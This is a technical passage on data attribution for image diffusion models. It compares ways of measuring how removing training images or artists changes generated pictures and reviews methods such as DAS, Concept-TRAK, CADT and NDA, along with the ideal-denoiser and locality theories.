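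Removing the top-ranked 40% of contributors and retraining lowered the Inception Score by 23.2% with the Shapley ranking, compared with 17.3% with the leave-one-out ranking. Keeping only the top 60% raised the score by 17.0%, so some of the classes had been lowering it. For the artists, removing the top 40% lowered the beauty score by only 1.9%. That could be because Stable Diffusion had already learned to make attractive pictures before this experiment trained it on the 258 artists' work, and the experiment removed none of that earlier training data.

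With this shortcut, a pruned model may also retain something from the contributors it is supposed never to have seen, because it starts from a model trained on all of them and, for the artists, gets only 200 steps of further training. Lin and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded as the number of steps goes to infinity, but their proof requires a convex loss (one with a single valley), and a neural network's loss is not convex.

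### Retraining as a random draw

The formulas so far treat $\theta(S)$ as the one result of training on $S$, although a different training seed gives a different model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat each training as a random draw. Let $X$ be the measurement on a model trained on $D$ with a random training seed, and $Y$ the same for $D \setminus U$. Distributional influence is the difference between the distributions of $X$ and $Y$, and there are several ways to express it as a number:

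- Mean influence is $\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)$, the difference between the averages.
- Variance influence is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$, the increase in spread when the unit is missing.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance $\mathcal{W}_2(X, Y)$. With equal numbers of runs on each side, sort both lists of results, pair lowest with lowest and so on up, and take the root mean square of the gaps.

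For example, suppose that models trained on everything are equally likely to score 4 or 6, and that models trained without the unit are equally likely to score 0 or 10. Both average 5, so the mean influence is zero. But removing the unit raises the variance by 24, from 1 to 25, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 4. Comparing only the averages would not reveal that including the unit makes the scores more consistent.

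Lewis made a similar change to allow for chance. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without that cause. The effect of the two clock photographs can then be measured as a change in probability. Suppose the clock appears in 84% of training runs with both copies, 60% with one and none with neither. Leave-one-out gives each copy 24 percentage points, and the Shapley value gives each 42. A model retrained once without one copy might or might not generate the clock.

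Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues show how much it matters which number is used to measure the effect of removing a point. They fit curves to a small synthetic set of points and measured the curve's height at one position. Removing the point $x_{30}$ changed the average height the most, but the most influential point by Wasserstein distance was $x_{31}$. Removing $x_{31}$ changed the average only modestly but made the curves from different training runs vary far more.

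The pattern was similar on real data, for one network that predicts the strength of concrete and another that recognises handwritten digits. They chose 20 different random tenths of the training data, trained 50 networks without each one, and ranked the 20 removals by their influence on many test examples. On average, only about half of the top two removals by mean were also in the top two by Wasserstein distance, and about a tenth were also in the top two by variance.

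Measuring the effect of removing a unit can take a very large number of trainings. If removal shifts the average by a tenth of the usual spread between training seeds, it takes about 800 trainings with the unit and 800 without for the shift to reach twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues trained 500 concrete networks on the full data and, for each of four examples, another 500 without that example. For individual networks, predictions of the effect of leaving out one example had almost no correlation with the actual results. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%. The test covered only four examples, but it suggests that random variation between trainings can hide a real effect if the model is retrained only once.

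If averages are easier to predict than single runs, a list of images to remove should work better when it is based on several models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues tested this with ten image classifiers. For each classifier, they used influence functions to pick the 5,000 training images whose removal should help it most, then retrained it without them from the same training seed. They also made a single list of 5,000 images from the average prediction over all ten classifiers, and retrained every classifier without those. The shared list improved accuracy more on average, although the separate lists should have done at least as well if the predictions for each seed had been accurate.

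Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also consider a distribution of models, but they get it by randomly varying one trained model instead of training new ones. They define an example's influence as the rate at which the measurement, averaged over these variations, changes with the example's weight. This rate equals minus the covariance, across the variations, between the loss on the example and the measurement. For instance, if variations that fit a training image badly also tend to fit a generated picture badly, giving the training image more weight should improve the fit to the picture.

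Evidence on distributional influence in diffusion models is limited. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues trained five latent diffusion models on a collection of artworks, changing only the training seed. For several generated pictures, they used influence functions to predict which training images, if left out, would most change the loss on that picture. They ranked the images by Wasserstein distance, by mean, and by the prediction from one model alone, and the top artworks differed between the rankings. They did not retrain any diffusion model without the top-ranked artworks, so it is unknown which ranking is most accurate, and five models are few for estimating a spread.

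## What counts as a change in the output

Removing an artist's paintings from the training set changes the model's parameters, and nearly any change in the parameters changes the model's output in some way. Whether the effect is large or negligible depends on how it is measured. In this section, $\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on all the data, and $\theta'$ for the parameters after training from scratch without the removed data.

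### The picture from a fixed noise seed

Fix the prompt and use a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so that the starting noise $x_T$ alone determines the picture. Call that picture $G_\theta(x_T)$. The size of the change in it is

$$\big\| G_{\theta'}(x_T) - G_\theta(x_T) \big\|$$

which is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. It suits anyone who is asking about one particular picture.

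Pixel distance doesn't always match what a viewer would notice. If the retrained model generates the same car a few pixels further left, the distance may be as large as for a different car. Researchers therefore often also compare embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. An embedding is a list of numbers, and CLIP gives similar embeddings to images with similar content. A small shift hardly changes the embedding, but a change in brushwork may not change it much either.

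The pairing of seeds with pictures is also somewhat arbitrary. Suppose we add a line to a trained model's sampling program that multiplies the starting noise by −1. A Gaussian draw and its negative are equally likely, so the program still generates the same pictures with the same frequencies. But nearly every seed now gives a different picture, and one that used to give a horse may give a car. If we compare outputs seed by seed, they have changed almost completely, even though the parameters and training data are the same.

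Ordinary retraining is unlikely to produce an exact flip. With this kind of sampler, the best possible denoiser for a given distribution of images determines which image each seed produces, so two well-trained models of the same distribution should produce roughly the same image from the same seed. Partial rearrangements are easier to get, because a small difference between the denoisers in the early steps can change a picture's whole layout.

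An artist still needs the seed-by-seed comparison to find out whether a particular picture depends on her work. It is the wrong comparison for someone asking whether a generator can produce their face at all, because the flipped program can produce every face the original could.

### The probability of a given picture

Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that the most natural question is how the training data affected the probability of generating a picture $x$. The influence of removing a unit is then

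$$\log p_{\theta'}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

This measure covers all seeds at once, and flipping the sign of the noise leaves it at zero. It can also detect changes that no single seed would reveal. Suppose a picture is one pixel with a brightness between 0 and 255, and the original model generates $100 + x_T$ while the retrained model generates $100 + 2x_T$. Retraining has halved the probability density at 100, from about 0.40 to 0.20. Yet the seed $x_T = 0$ gives exactly 100 in both models, and for 99.7% of seeds the two results differ by less than three brightness levels, which nobody would notice.

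The same problem arises with rare pictures. Suppose 4 seeds in 10,000 give a recognisable likeness of someone, and leaving that person's photographs out of the training data reduces this to 2 in 10,000. Comparing individual seeds wouldn't reveal the halving, because most show no likeness before or after, and a seed that did show one either still does or doesn't. With separate random seeds for each model, it would take about 60,000 pictures from each for the drop to reach twice its standard error. Using the same seeds for both models would cut that to about 20,000 from each, provided the removal adds no new likenesses.

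Log-probability can also be far too sensitive. Suppose a model generates close variations on a picture of 3,072 colour values, with each value varying independently by about two brightness levels. If retraining shifts the centre of each value by a fifth of a level, the density at the original picture falls by a factor of almost five million. The model still generates pictures that look the same, just as often as before, but someone in a copyright case might take the drop to mean that it had almost lost the ability to produce the work. The copyright owner needs the total probability of all the pictures close enough to count as copies, which is harder to compute.

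A probability density also requires continuous values, so researchers add a random fraction to each whole-number colour value before computing the density. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, for models trained on enough images, the log-probability of a generated image hardly depends on which half of the training data was left out.

### Loss, ELBO and the sampling path

Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider three replacements for the log-probability. Two of them, the loss on the picture and its ELBO, can disagree because they weight the noise levels differently. Suppose that removing a unit raises the error at a high noise level by 0.02 and lowers it at a low noise level by 0.01. With equal weights, the total error rises by 0.01, so the model seems to fit the picture worse. If the ELBO gives the low noise level ten times the weight, the weighted error falls by 0.08, so the model seems to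 fit it better.

The ELBO can also mislead because it is only a lower bound on the log-probability, so it can change when the log-probability doesn't. For example, the log-probability could be −100 in both models while the ELBO drops from −102 to −105.

When Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to predict changes in the ELBO or the log-probability, their rankings were more accurate if they used the predicted change in the loss instead. They traced part of this to noise levels. The predicted change in error at a high noise level is often a good guide to the actual change at a lower one, sometimes better than the prediction for the lower level itself. The loss can therefore be useful for prediction even if nobody wants to know it for its own sake, so good test results for loss-based scores are no reason to think that artists or courts should care about the loss.

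The third quantity is $p_\theta(x_{0:T})$, the probability of the path that led to the picture, which is easy to compute if the program has stored every intermediate step. Other paths can lead to the same picture, so this probability can change even when the picture's overall probability doesn't. Suppose only two paths lead to a picture, with probabilities of 6 and 2 in a million, and removing a unit swaps those probabilities. The probability of the first path falls by two thirds, but the picture's probability remains 8 in a million. The measurement also fails if the sampler adds no fresh noise, because each step then has only one possible result and any change to the denoiser makes the old path impossible.

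### The distance between two models' predictions

Suppose that the true noise at some pixel is 0, the original model predicts +0.1 and the retrained model predicts −0.1. Both have a squared error of 0.01, so the change in loss is zero, although the models would push the pixel in opposite directions. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, argue from such cases that the loss is the wrong measurement. A difference in loss compares each model with the truth, whereas the aim is to compare the models with each other. Their method, DAS, therefore estimates

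$$\mathbb{E}_{t,e}\,\big\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, t) \big\|^2$$

on noisy versions of the generated picture. In the example this is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

To see how the two measurements are related, write $a$ and $b$ for the original and retrained models' predictions and $e$ for the true noise:

$$\|a-e\|^2 - \|b-e\|^2 = \|a-b\|^2 + 2\,(a-b)\cdot(b-e)$$

In the example, this gives $0 = 0.04 - 0.04$. The difference in loss is the distance between the predictions plus a term that depends on the true value, and that term can cancel the distance. Lin, Tao and colleagues make the same argument for whole probability distributions. Their printed equation omits a term, but the conclusion still holds when the term is restored.

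D-TRAK, an earlier method, estimates the change in the size of the prediction, $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$. It doesn't compare the prediction with the true noise, but it also misses a change from +0.1 to −0.1, because both have the same size.

Lin, Tao and colleagues checked their argument with a small diffusion model trained on 5,000 photographs of cars and horses. They removed 1,000 random photographs, retrained, and regenerated pictures from the same noise seeds, which gave them 60 pairs. The pixel distance within a pair had a correlation of 0.257 with the difference in loss and 0.485 with the difference in predictions. In two pairs, the loss differed by 0.0007, the smallest difference of all, yet the pictures were among the five most different.

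These results support the argument, though not strongly. With 60 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with pixel distance runs from about 0 to 0.48 for the loss and from 0.26 to 0.66 for the predictions. Even at a correlation of 0.485, the predictions account for less than a quarter of the variation in pixel distance. Because the removed photographs were random, the test compares how well each measurement tracks changes in the pictures, regardless of what caused them.

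A second test removed the 1,000 photographs that a method ranked as most influential on each picture. After retraining, the average pixel distance was 10.58 for DAS, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK, which estimates the change in loss. The order was the same on a collection of artworks. These results fit the argument, although the methods differ in other details of their calculations.

Lin, Tao and colleagues also offer a less convincing thought experiment, which compares losses on two different pictures. If a model generates a cat, and retraining it without cat pictures makes it generate a dog from the same seed, the cat's loss in the old model may equal the dog's loss in the new one. But loss-based methods compare the loss on the *same* picture in both models, and a model trained without cats would probably have a much higher loss on the cat.

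The way they score their method is also in tension with their argument for it. In most of their tests they measure the loss, reasoning that the last term in the equation above is zero. If that were always so, the difference in loss would equal the distance between the predictions, and there would be no case for DAS. The term does average out to zero over the images that the retrained model has learned to denoise perfectly, but not for one fixed picture. Good scores on those tests show that DAS is useful for predicting the loss, but not that the loss is the wrong thing to predict.

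The distance is never negative, so it can't distinguish training images that make a picture more likely from those that make it less likely. Averaging distances also doesn't cancel out random variation between trainings. Suppose removing a unit has no effect, but each training adds an independent random error to the prediction, typically 0.1 in size. Over many pairs of models, the average difference in loss is zero, but the average squared distance is 0.02.

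### How often a class or style appears

Some questions concern everything a model generates. One can take 10,000 outputs of each model, have a classifier label them, and compare the share of each class or style. For the celebrity faces described earlier, Lin, Lu and colleagues reduced such shares to a single number, the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of faces in cluster $k$. It is highest when all clusters are equally common.

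The loss is a poor guide to qualities such as beauty or diversity, because training doesn't optimise them directly. A training image can greatly affect how well a model predicts noise while barely affecting how varied its generated faces are. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a method for crediting the contributors to text-to-image models, starts from this mismatch.

The output can also change without changing the entropy, or even the shares. If one group falls from 30% of the faces to 10% while another rises from 10% to 30%, the shares change but the entropy stays the same. If a developer removes Monet's paintings from the training data and the model still generates Impressionist paintings a tenth of the time, but none with water lilies, the share of Impressionist paintings stays the same too.

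### A single concept within a picture

A company that owns a cartoon character may not care about the rest of the picture. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, use the example of a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu. Methods that score the whole picture tend to pick out training images of other things drawn in pencil. Park and colleagues instead ask how a training image affects the chance that a concept $c$ appears:

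$$p_\theta(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\big[\,p(c \mid x_0)\,\big]$$

In the global version, $x_0$ ranges over everything the model generates for a prompt, so the measure is how often the concept appears. In the local version, $x_0$ is one generated picture. Changing the training data can change how strongly the model associates the word "Pikachu" with that picture's pixels, but not whether the picture shows Pikachu, because it has already been generated.

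Concept-TRAK measures this association by running the denoiser twice on the same noisy picture, once with the prompt "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and once with "pencil drawing". The difference between the two predictions gives a direction towards more Pikachu. For each training image, the method computes a second direction, towards reproducing that image. The image scores high if strengthening the two directions would require similar changes to the model's parameters, as estimated from gradients.

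To test it, Park and colleagues trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had the model generate red triangles. They looked at the ten top-ranked training images, and the table shows the percentage of those images that had the right shape or colour.

| Method | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 80% | 90% |
| DAS | 100% | 0% |
| D-TRAK | 100% | 0% |
| TRAK | 60% | 30% |

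DAS and D-TRAK score poorly on colour, but no single ranking could have scored higher overall. The training set has no red triangles, so no training image matches the picture in both shape and colour, and the percentages that match each can't add up to more than 100. Concept-TRAK avoids this limit by making a separate ranking for each concept. The same limit applies in the test on faces, where the training set has no smiling men with glasses. A single ranking could average at most 67% over the three attributes. DAS reached that maximum, and Concept-TRAK averaged 97%. These experiments show that shape and colour need separate rankings, but they are weak evidence of how good each method's ranking is.

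The comparison is more informative for Stable Diffusion. Park and colleagues searched 100,000 training images and had a vision-language model check what the top ten contained. For cats and dogs in the style of graffiti or stained glass, over 90% of the images showed the relevant object or style, compared with under 5% for the other methods. For jaguars, only 19% did, and some of the images showed tigers instead. Park and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion may have learned about jaguars partly from similar animals. If so, ranking a tiger highly could be correct, but the test would count it as an error.

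These tests check whether a training image contains the concept, not whether the concept would become rarer without that image. A benchmark with a known source comes a little closer. Park and colleagues used a few example images to teach the text encoder a new word, then generated pictures with that word. The examples certainly influenced those pictures, since the word would mean nothing without them. On 48 such pictures, Concept-TRAK's ten highest-ranked images included 95.5% of the examples, from a pool that also held 100,000 other images. But the examples shaped only the new word and none of the denoiser's parameters, so this case differs from that of an artist whose paintings were in the training set.

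Park and colleagues give two reasons for not using the linear datamodeling score. First, it requires retraining dozens of models. Second, if a concept is common, a random half of the data still contains enough examples to teach it, and the concept's frequency in the output drops sharply only after most of those examples are removed. That is a fair objection to a test that adds up individual scores. The duplicate clock photographs raise the same problem, because if the model can learn the concept from half of the examples, leaving out any single one has almost no effect.

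### Changing the prompt instead of the data

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, propose CADT, another method for single concepts. They argue that a single score does not show when during generation a training image matters. They found 12 pairs of butterfly photographs with nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores for the same generated butterfly, and compared the denoiser's internal response to each photograph. The median distance between responses was 0.656 for the two photographs in a pair, compared with 0.451 for the same photograph with different random noise. Photographs with nearly equal scores can therefore produce different responses, though this matters little to someone who only needs to divide a payment.

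CADT works as follows:

1. Add noise to a picture and run the denoiser on it with a prompt that names the concept.
2. Run it again on the same noisy picture with the concept replaced in the prompt, and subtract one set of internal activations from the other.
3. Repeat this at several noise levels, recording how strong the difference is and how its direction changes.
4. Do the same for every training image, and rank the training images by how closely their records match that of the generated picture.

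Zhang and colleagues call the second step a counterfactual, but it changes the prompt and leaves the training data unchanged. Both runs use the same parameters $\theta$, and neither uses $\theta'$. *GUDA* uses the same word for a comparison between models trained with and without a group of images, which is the sense that matters to an artist or a developer. A training image can produce the same response as a generated picture even if training on that image did nothing to cause the picture. Zhang and colleagues also derive an exact formula for removing one training image's record from the comparison, but they state that this isn't equivalent to removing the image and retraining.

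On a set of five art styles, 89% of CADT's top ten training images had the style of the generated picture, but only 15% showed the right object, a cat or a dog. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because Stable Diffusion had learned cats and dogs before they trained it further on the art.

In an appendix they do remove data and retrain, using a set of artworks in two styles, ukiyo-e and Post-Impressionism. In the first experiment they removed all the images of one style and compared the result with removing equally many images at random. Let $L^{c}$ be the average denoising error after removing style $c$, and $L^{r}$ the error after random removal. They computed

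$$\Delta_c = \big[L^{c}(Q_c) - L^{r}(Q_c)\big] - \big[L^{c}(Q_o) - L^{r}(Q_o)\big]$$

where $Q_c$ is a set of test pictures in the removed style and $Q_o$ a set in the other. The result was $1.269 \times 10^{-3}$ for ukiyo-e and $1.458 \times 10^{-3}$ for Post-Impressionism. Both are positive, so removing a style raised the error on that style by more than the smaller training set can explain. This is real evidence about removing data, but it would be surprising if a model didn't get worse at a style it was no longer trained on. The experiment doesn't use CADT's rankings at all, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

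In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the images that CADT ranked highest and retrained the model several times, then did the same with equally many random images. Removing the top-ranked images moved the parameters further and more consistently than removing random ones. They show this in plots but don't give a number for the size of the difference, and they didn't test images selected by another method. A shift in the parameters also doesn't show that the concept became rarer in the generated pictures.

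### Choosing a measurement

A meaningful measurement has to refer to a stated intervention: which unit is missing, from which stage of training, and what the model trains on instead. CADT's scores don't meet this condition because only the prompt changes.

The measurement also has to concern something the person asking cares about. Most of the quantities in this section are useful to someone, but only a few are useful to any one person. The owner of a character needs to know how often the model generates that character, whereas an artist who suspects that one generated picture draws on her work needs to know what the same seed would produce if the model had been trained without it.

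The effect has to be larger than the variation between training seeds. For a quantity that can go up or down, such as the loss, one can average over several trainings with the unit and several without. A distance needs a baseline. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the predictions of two models trained on all the data with different training seeds, and $b$ and $b'$ those of two models trained without the unit. Then

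$$\mathbb{E}\|a-b\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|a-a'\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|b-b'\|^2$$

is the squared distance between the two average predictions. When a removal has no effect and the random errors are 0.1, this is $0.02 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0$, as it should be. It would miss a unit that only makes the models more consistent with each other, for which the spread itself has to be the measurement.

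Finally, retraining must be able to show that a claimed effect is wrong. To test Concept-TRAK, someone could remove the 500 top-ranked images of Pikachu, retrain several times, and count how often Pikachu appears across a fixed list of prompts and seeds. They would then repeat the test, removing 500 randomly chosen images of Pikachu instead. If Pikachu became equally rare both times, the method would have found images of Pikachu, but not the most influential ones.

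## A case where the effect can be computed exactly

Finding the exact effect of removing an image from a neural network's training set requires training the network again. If the denoiser could be any function, we wouldn't need to retrain it. The function with the lowest possible training loss, called the ideal denoiser, has a formula that contains every training image, so we can delete an image from the formula and see what changes.

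### The best possible prediction

Dividing the noisy image $x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e$ by $a_t$ gives $y = x_0 + h e$, where $y = x_t/a_t$ and $h = s_t/a_t$ is the noise level relative to the image. Any training image could have produced a given $y$, each with a different draw of noise. Training draws all images equally often, so the probability that $y$ came from image $x_i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\|y - x_j\|^2 / 2h^2\big)}$$

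These weights add up to 1, and images farther from $y$ get smaller weights because noise is less likely to turn them into $y$.

If the denoiser predicts the clean image $D$, its average squared error at $y$ is $\sum_i w_i \|D - x_i\|^2$. (The error in the predicted noise is this divided by $h^2$, so the same $D$ minimises both.) *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the minimum by setting the gradient to zero. Here that means $2\sum_i w_i (D - x_i) = 0$, which gives

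$$D = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The best prediction is therefore a weighted average of the training images. The ideal denoiser makes the best prediction separately for each $y$ and noise level, whereas a network has to make all its predictions with the same parameters.

### Removing and adding an image

Removing image $i$ takes one term out of the average and scales up the other weights by $1/(1-w_i)$, so that they add up to 1 again. The new prediction is $(D - w_i x_i)/(1-w_i)$, and the shift is

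$$D_{\text{without } i} - D = \frac{w_i\,(D - x_i)}{1 - w_i}$$

The prediction moves directly away from the removed image. For a unit of several images, such as an artist's paintings, the formula still holds if $w_i$ is their total weight and $x_i$ is their weighted average.

To add an image $u$, let $c$ be its term $\exp(-\|y-u\|^2/2h^2)$ divided by the sum of the same terms for the existing images. Its weight after joining is $c/(1+c)$, and the shift is

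$$D_{\text{with } u} - D = \frac{c\,(u - D)}{1 + c}$$

If $u$ is a second copy of image $i$, then $c = w_i$. The formulas for removing an image and adding a copy of it therefore differ only in the direction of the shift and the sign in the denominator.

Influence functions extrapolate from a small change in the image's weight, which leaves out the denominator. Their first-order estimate is $w_i(D - x_i)$ for removing the image and $w_i(x_i - D)$ for adding a second copy.

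### Two training points

Suppose the training set is just the numbers −1 and +1, the noisy input $y$ is 0.5 and the noise level $h$ is 1. The weights are 0.269 for −1 and 0.731 for +1, so the prediction is 0.462.

| Change | New prediction | True shift | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove +1 | −1 | −1.462 | −0.393 |
| Remove −1 | +1 | +0.538 | +0.393 |
| Add a second +1 | 0.689 | +0.227 | +0.393 |
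| Add a second −1 | 0.152 | −0.310 | −0.393 |

The estimate is too small for both removals and too large for both additions. It also makes the two points look equally important, although removing +1 has almost three times the effect of removing −1.

The true effect of a removal is $1/(1-w_i)$ times the estimate. At a weight of 0.01 the difference is 1%, but at 0.99 the estimate is a hundred times too small. For adding a second copy, the factor is $1/(1+w_i)$, so the estimate is never more than twice the true shift. Linear estimates are therefore least accurate for removing a training point that dominates the average. If the noise level in the worked example falls to 0.3, the weight of the training point at +1 rises to 0.99999. Removing that point still moves the prediction by 2, to −1, while the first-order estimate is 0.00003.

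A similar factor appears in estimates for real networks. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction of $1/(1-\text{leverage})$, where leverage measures how strongly a training example determines the network's fit to that same example. The paper omits this correction and one other from its scores because neither changed the rankings much. We'd expect this if no single image dominates, but a ranking can also stay the same when the estimated effect sizes are badly wrong.

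### Why the ideal model can only copy

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) uses a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. Black pixels are −1 and white pixels are +1. If a noisy image's pixels average 0.5 at noise level 1, white is $e$ times as likely as black for a single pixel, as in the two-point example. Each further pixel multiplies the ratio by $e$, so it is about 8,100 to 1 for a 3×3 patch and $e^{1024}$ to 1 for a 32×32 image. With whole images, one training image usually has practically all the weight, even at high noise levels.

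Kamb and Ganguli describe a positive feedback loop: the closer the noisy image is to a training image, the larger that image's weight, and the more strongly the next step pulls towards it. At the end of the path, the sampler reaches the training image itself. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the ideal model's direction already points to a single training image before the first fifth of the path is over.

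With exact sampling, an ideal model trained on $N$ different images generates only those images, each with probability $1/N$. Attribution would be trivial, because removing the training image that a given noise seed produces would make that seed produce a different one, while removing any other image would usually leave the output unchanged.

### Local processing

Real diffusion models generate new images, so they can't have learned the ideal denoiser. They also depart from it in a consistent way. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) notes that networks trained separately on the same data often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical images.

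Kamb and Ganguli explain the departure for convolutional networks, which process images with small filters that slide across the picture. Such a network has two restrictions. Its prediction for a pixel depends only on a window around that pixel (locality), and it applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output (equivariance). They then work out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. It is again a weighted average, but each pixel $p$ now has its own:

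$$D(p) = \sum_{u} W(u \mid y_p)\, u_0$$

Here $y_p$ is the noisy patch around $p$, and the sum runs over every patch $u$ of the same size in any training image. The central pixel of $u$ is $u_0$, and the weight $W$ decreases as the distance between $u$ and $y_p$ grows, just as $w_i$ did for whole images.

Distant pixels can now match different training images, so the generated image is a mosaic of patches from them. Trained on the all-black and all-white images with 3-by-3 windows, this model can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. There are a vast number of such patterns.

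To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same 100 noise inputs to their formula and to trained networks. They measured how closely the pixel values agreed using $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The table shows medians, with the ideal denoiser for comparison.

| Network and training images | Local theory | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
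| U-Net, clothing | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture forms a leg regardless of how many are forming elsewhere.

These are strong results for predictions of individual pictures, but the theory was partly fitted, since Kamb and Ganguli chose the window size at each noise level to match the trained networks' behaviour. The clothing result also looks less impressive next to the ideal denoiser's 0.80. Agreement is weakest for the network with attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other directly. Stable Diffusion and similar models also rely on attention.

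We can apply the removal formula to the local model one pixel at a time. Let $W_i$ be the total weight, at one pixel, of all the patches from image $i$, and let $m_i$ be the weighted average of their central pixels. Removing the image shifts the prediction $D$ at that pixel by $W_i(D - m_i)/(1-W_i)$. A photograph of a car may have a large effect on a headlight and almost none on the sky behind it, because many other photographs contain similar patches of sky.

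Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, found similar windows in the best possible linear denoiser, which isn't convolutional, and traced them to correlations between pixels in the training images. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* reports that the most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's restrictions with locality that comes from the data. But *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) argues from simple experiments that neither locality nor the data's statistics is enough, because each network design produces its own distribution of images.

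If the windows come from the data, removing a large part of the training set changes both the windows and the available patches, so a formula with fixed windows would leave out part of the effect. Removing a single image among thousands should have a negligible effect on the windows.

### Limited capacity and early stopping

A network may also have too few parameters to store its training set. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial data from a known distribution. It compared the training losses of two denoisers, one that stores only some of the training points and one for the true distribution. The model size at which the first denoiser has the lower loss closely predicted the size at which trained models began to copy.

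Even a network with enough parameters takes a long time to approach the ideal denoiser. At low noise, the ideal denoiser changes abruptly between training images, and networks tend to learn smooth functions first. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. With 4 million parameters, the networks generated good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began only after about 300 steps per training image, which would be 3 million steps for 10,000 images. Stopping training between those two points produces a model that generates good faces without copying.

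### Predicting the new picture from a trained network

Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, start from the ideal denoiser but replace most of the formula with quantities from a trained network. They work with the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest, which is the predicted noise times $-1/s_t$. Let $\rho_t$ be the density of noisy images for the existing training data, $\nu_t$ the density for the images to be added, and $\eta$ the new images' share of the mixture. When $\eta$ starts to rise from zero, the score changes at the rate

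$$\frac{\nu_t(x_t)}{\rho_t(x_t)}\,\big(s^{\nu}_t(x_t) - s^{\rho}_t(x_t)\big)$$

where $s^{\nu}_t$ and $s^{\rho}_t$ are the scores for the new and the existing data. For an ideal denoiser and one of its own $N$ training images, this is the first-order shift $w_i(x_i - D)$ from before, multiplied by $N$ and by a factor that depends only on the noise level.

The method changes shares of the data, so its estimates differ from those obtained by reweighting one example when the training set is tiny. In the two-point example, it gives −0.786 for removing +1 and +0.262 for adding a second copy. Both are closer to the truth than the ±0.393 from reweighting, but they err in the same directions. With thousands of training images, the two methods give almost the same estimate.

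To predict the change in a finished picture, the program follows the path from a given noise seed and evaluates the formula at each step. It also tracks how the accumulated change alters the input to later steps, since a small early change can grow. This requires the trained network and the images being added or removed, but not the rest of the training set.

For one test, Scarvelis and Solomon trained a model on 10,000 celebrity photographs, then trained another from scratch on a mixture in which 495 photographs matching the description "a photo of an old man" had a tenth of the weight. For each noise seed, they computed the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the picture. The median correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.04 for a baseline that matched the original pictures to the new training data by distance. In a similar test that added printed characters to a set of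 handwritten digits, the medians were 0.31 and 0.15.

A correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in the changes, and it would be just as high if every predicted change were ten times too large. Each test also compares one original model with one retrained model, so differences between training runs may have lowered the correlation. Predictions were better when Scarvelis and Solomon trained the original model further on the new images alone, with median correlations of 0.66 for faces and 0.51 for digits. The baseline also rose, to 0.34 and 0.42. All four tests add a large group of images, so they are weak evidence about the effect of removing a single image. In the two-point example, the errors for removing a single point are much larger.

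### Scoring training images without the model

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, use the patch weights directly as attribution scores. Their method, NDA, needs the generated picture and the training images but no access to the model:

1. Add noise to the generated picture at each of five levels.
2. Compare the noisy patch around each pixel with every patch in the training set, and compute the weights $W$.
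3. For each training image, add up its 100 largest weights at that pixel.
4. Sum over the pixels and average over the noise levels.

NDA repeats the comparison at half resolution and combines the results. The weights for each noisy patch add up to 1 over the whole training set, so a patch of plain sky that appears in a thousand photographs adds very little to each photograph's score. An ordinary similarity search would give all thousand a high score.

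Zhao and colleagues tested the scores against models retrained on 64 random halves of the data. The table gives the linear datamodeling score for generated pictures.

| Training set | NDA | Best other method without the model | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cars and horses | 15.9% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| 5,000 faces | 13.9% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

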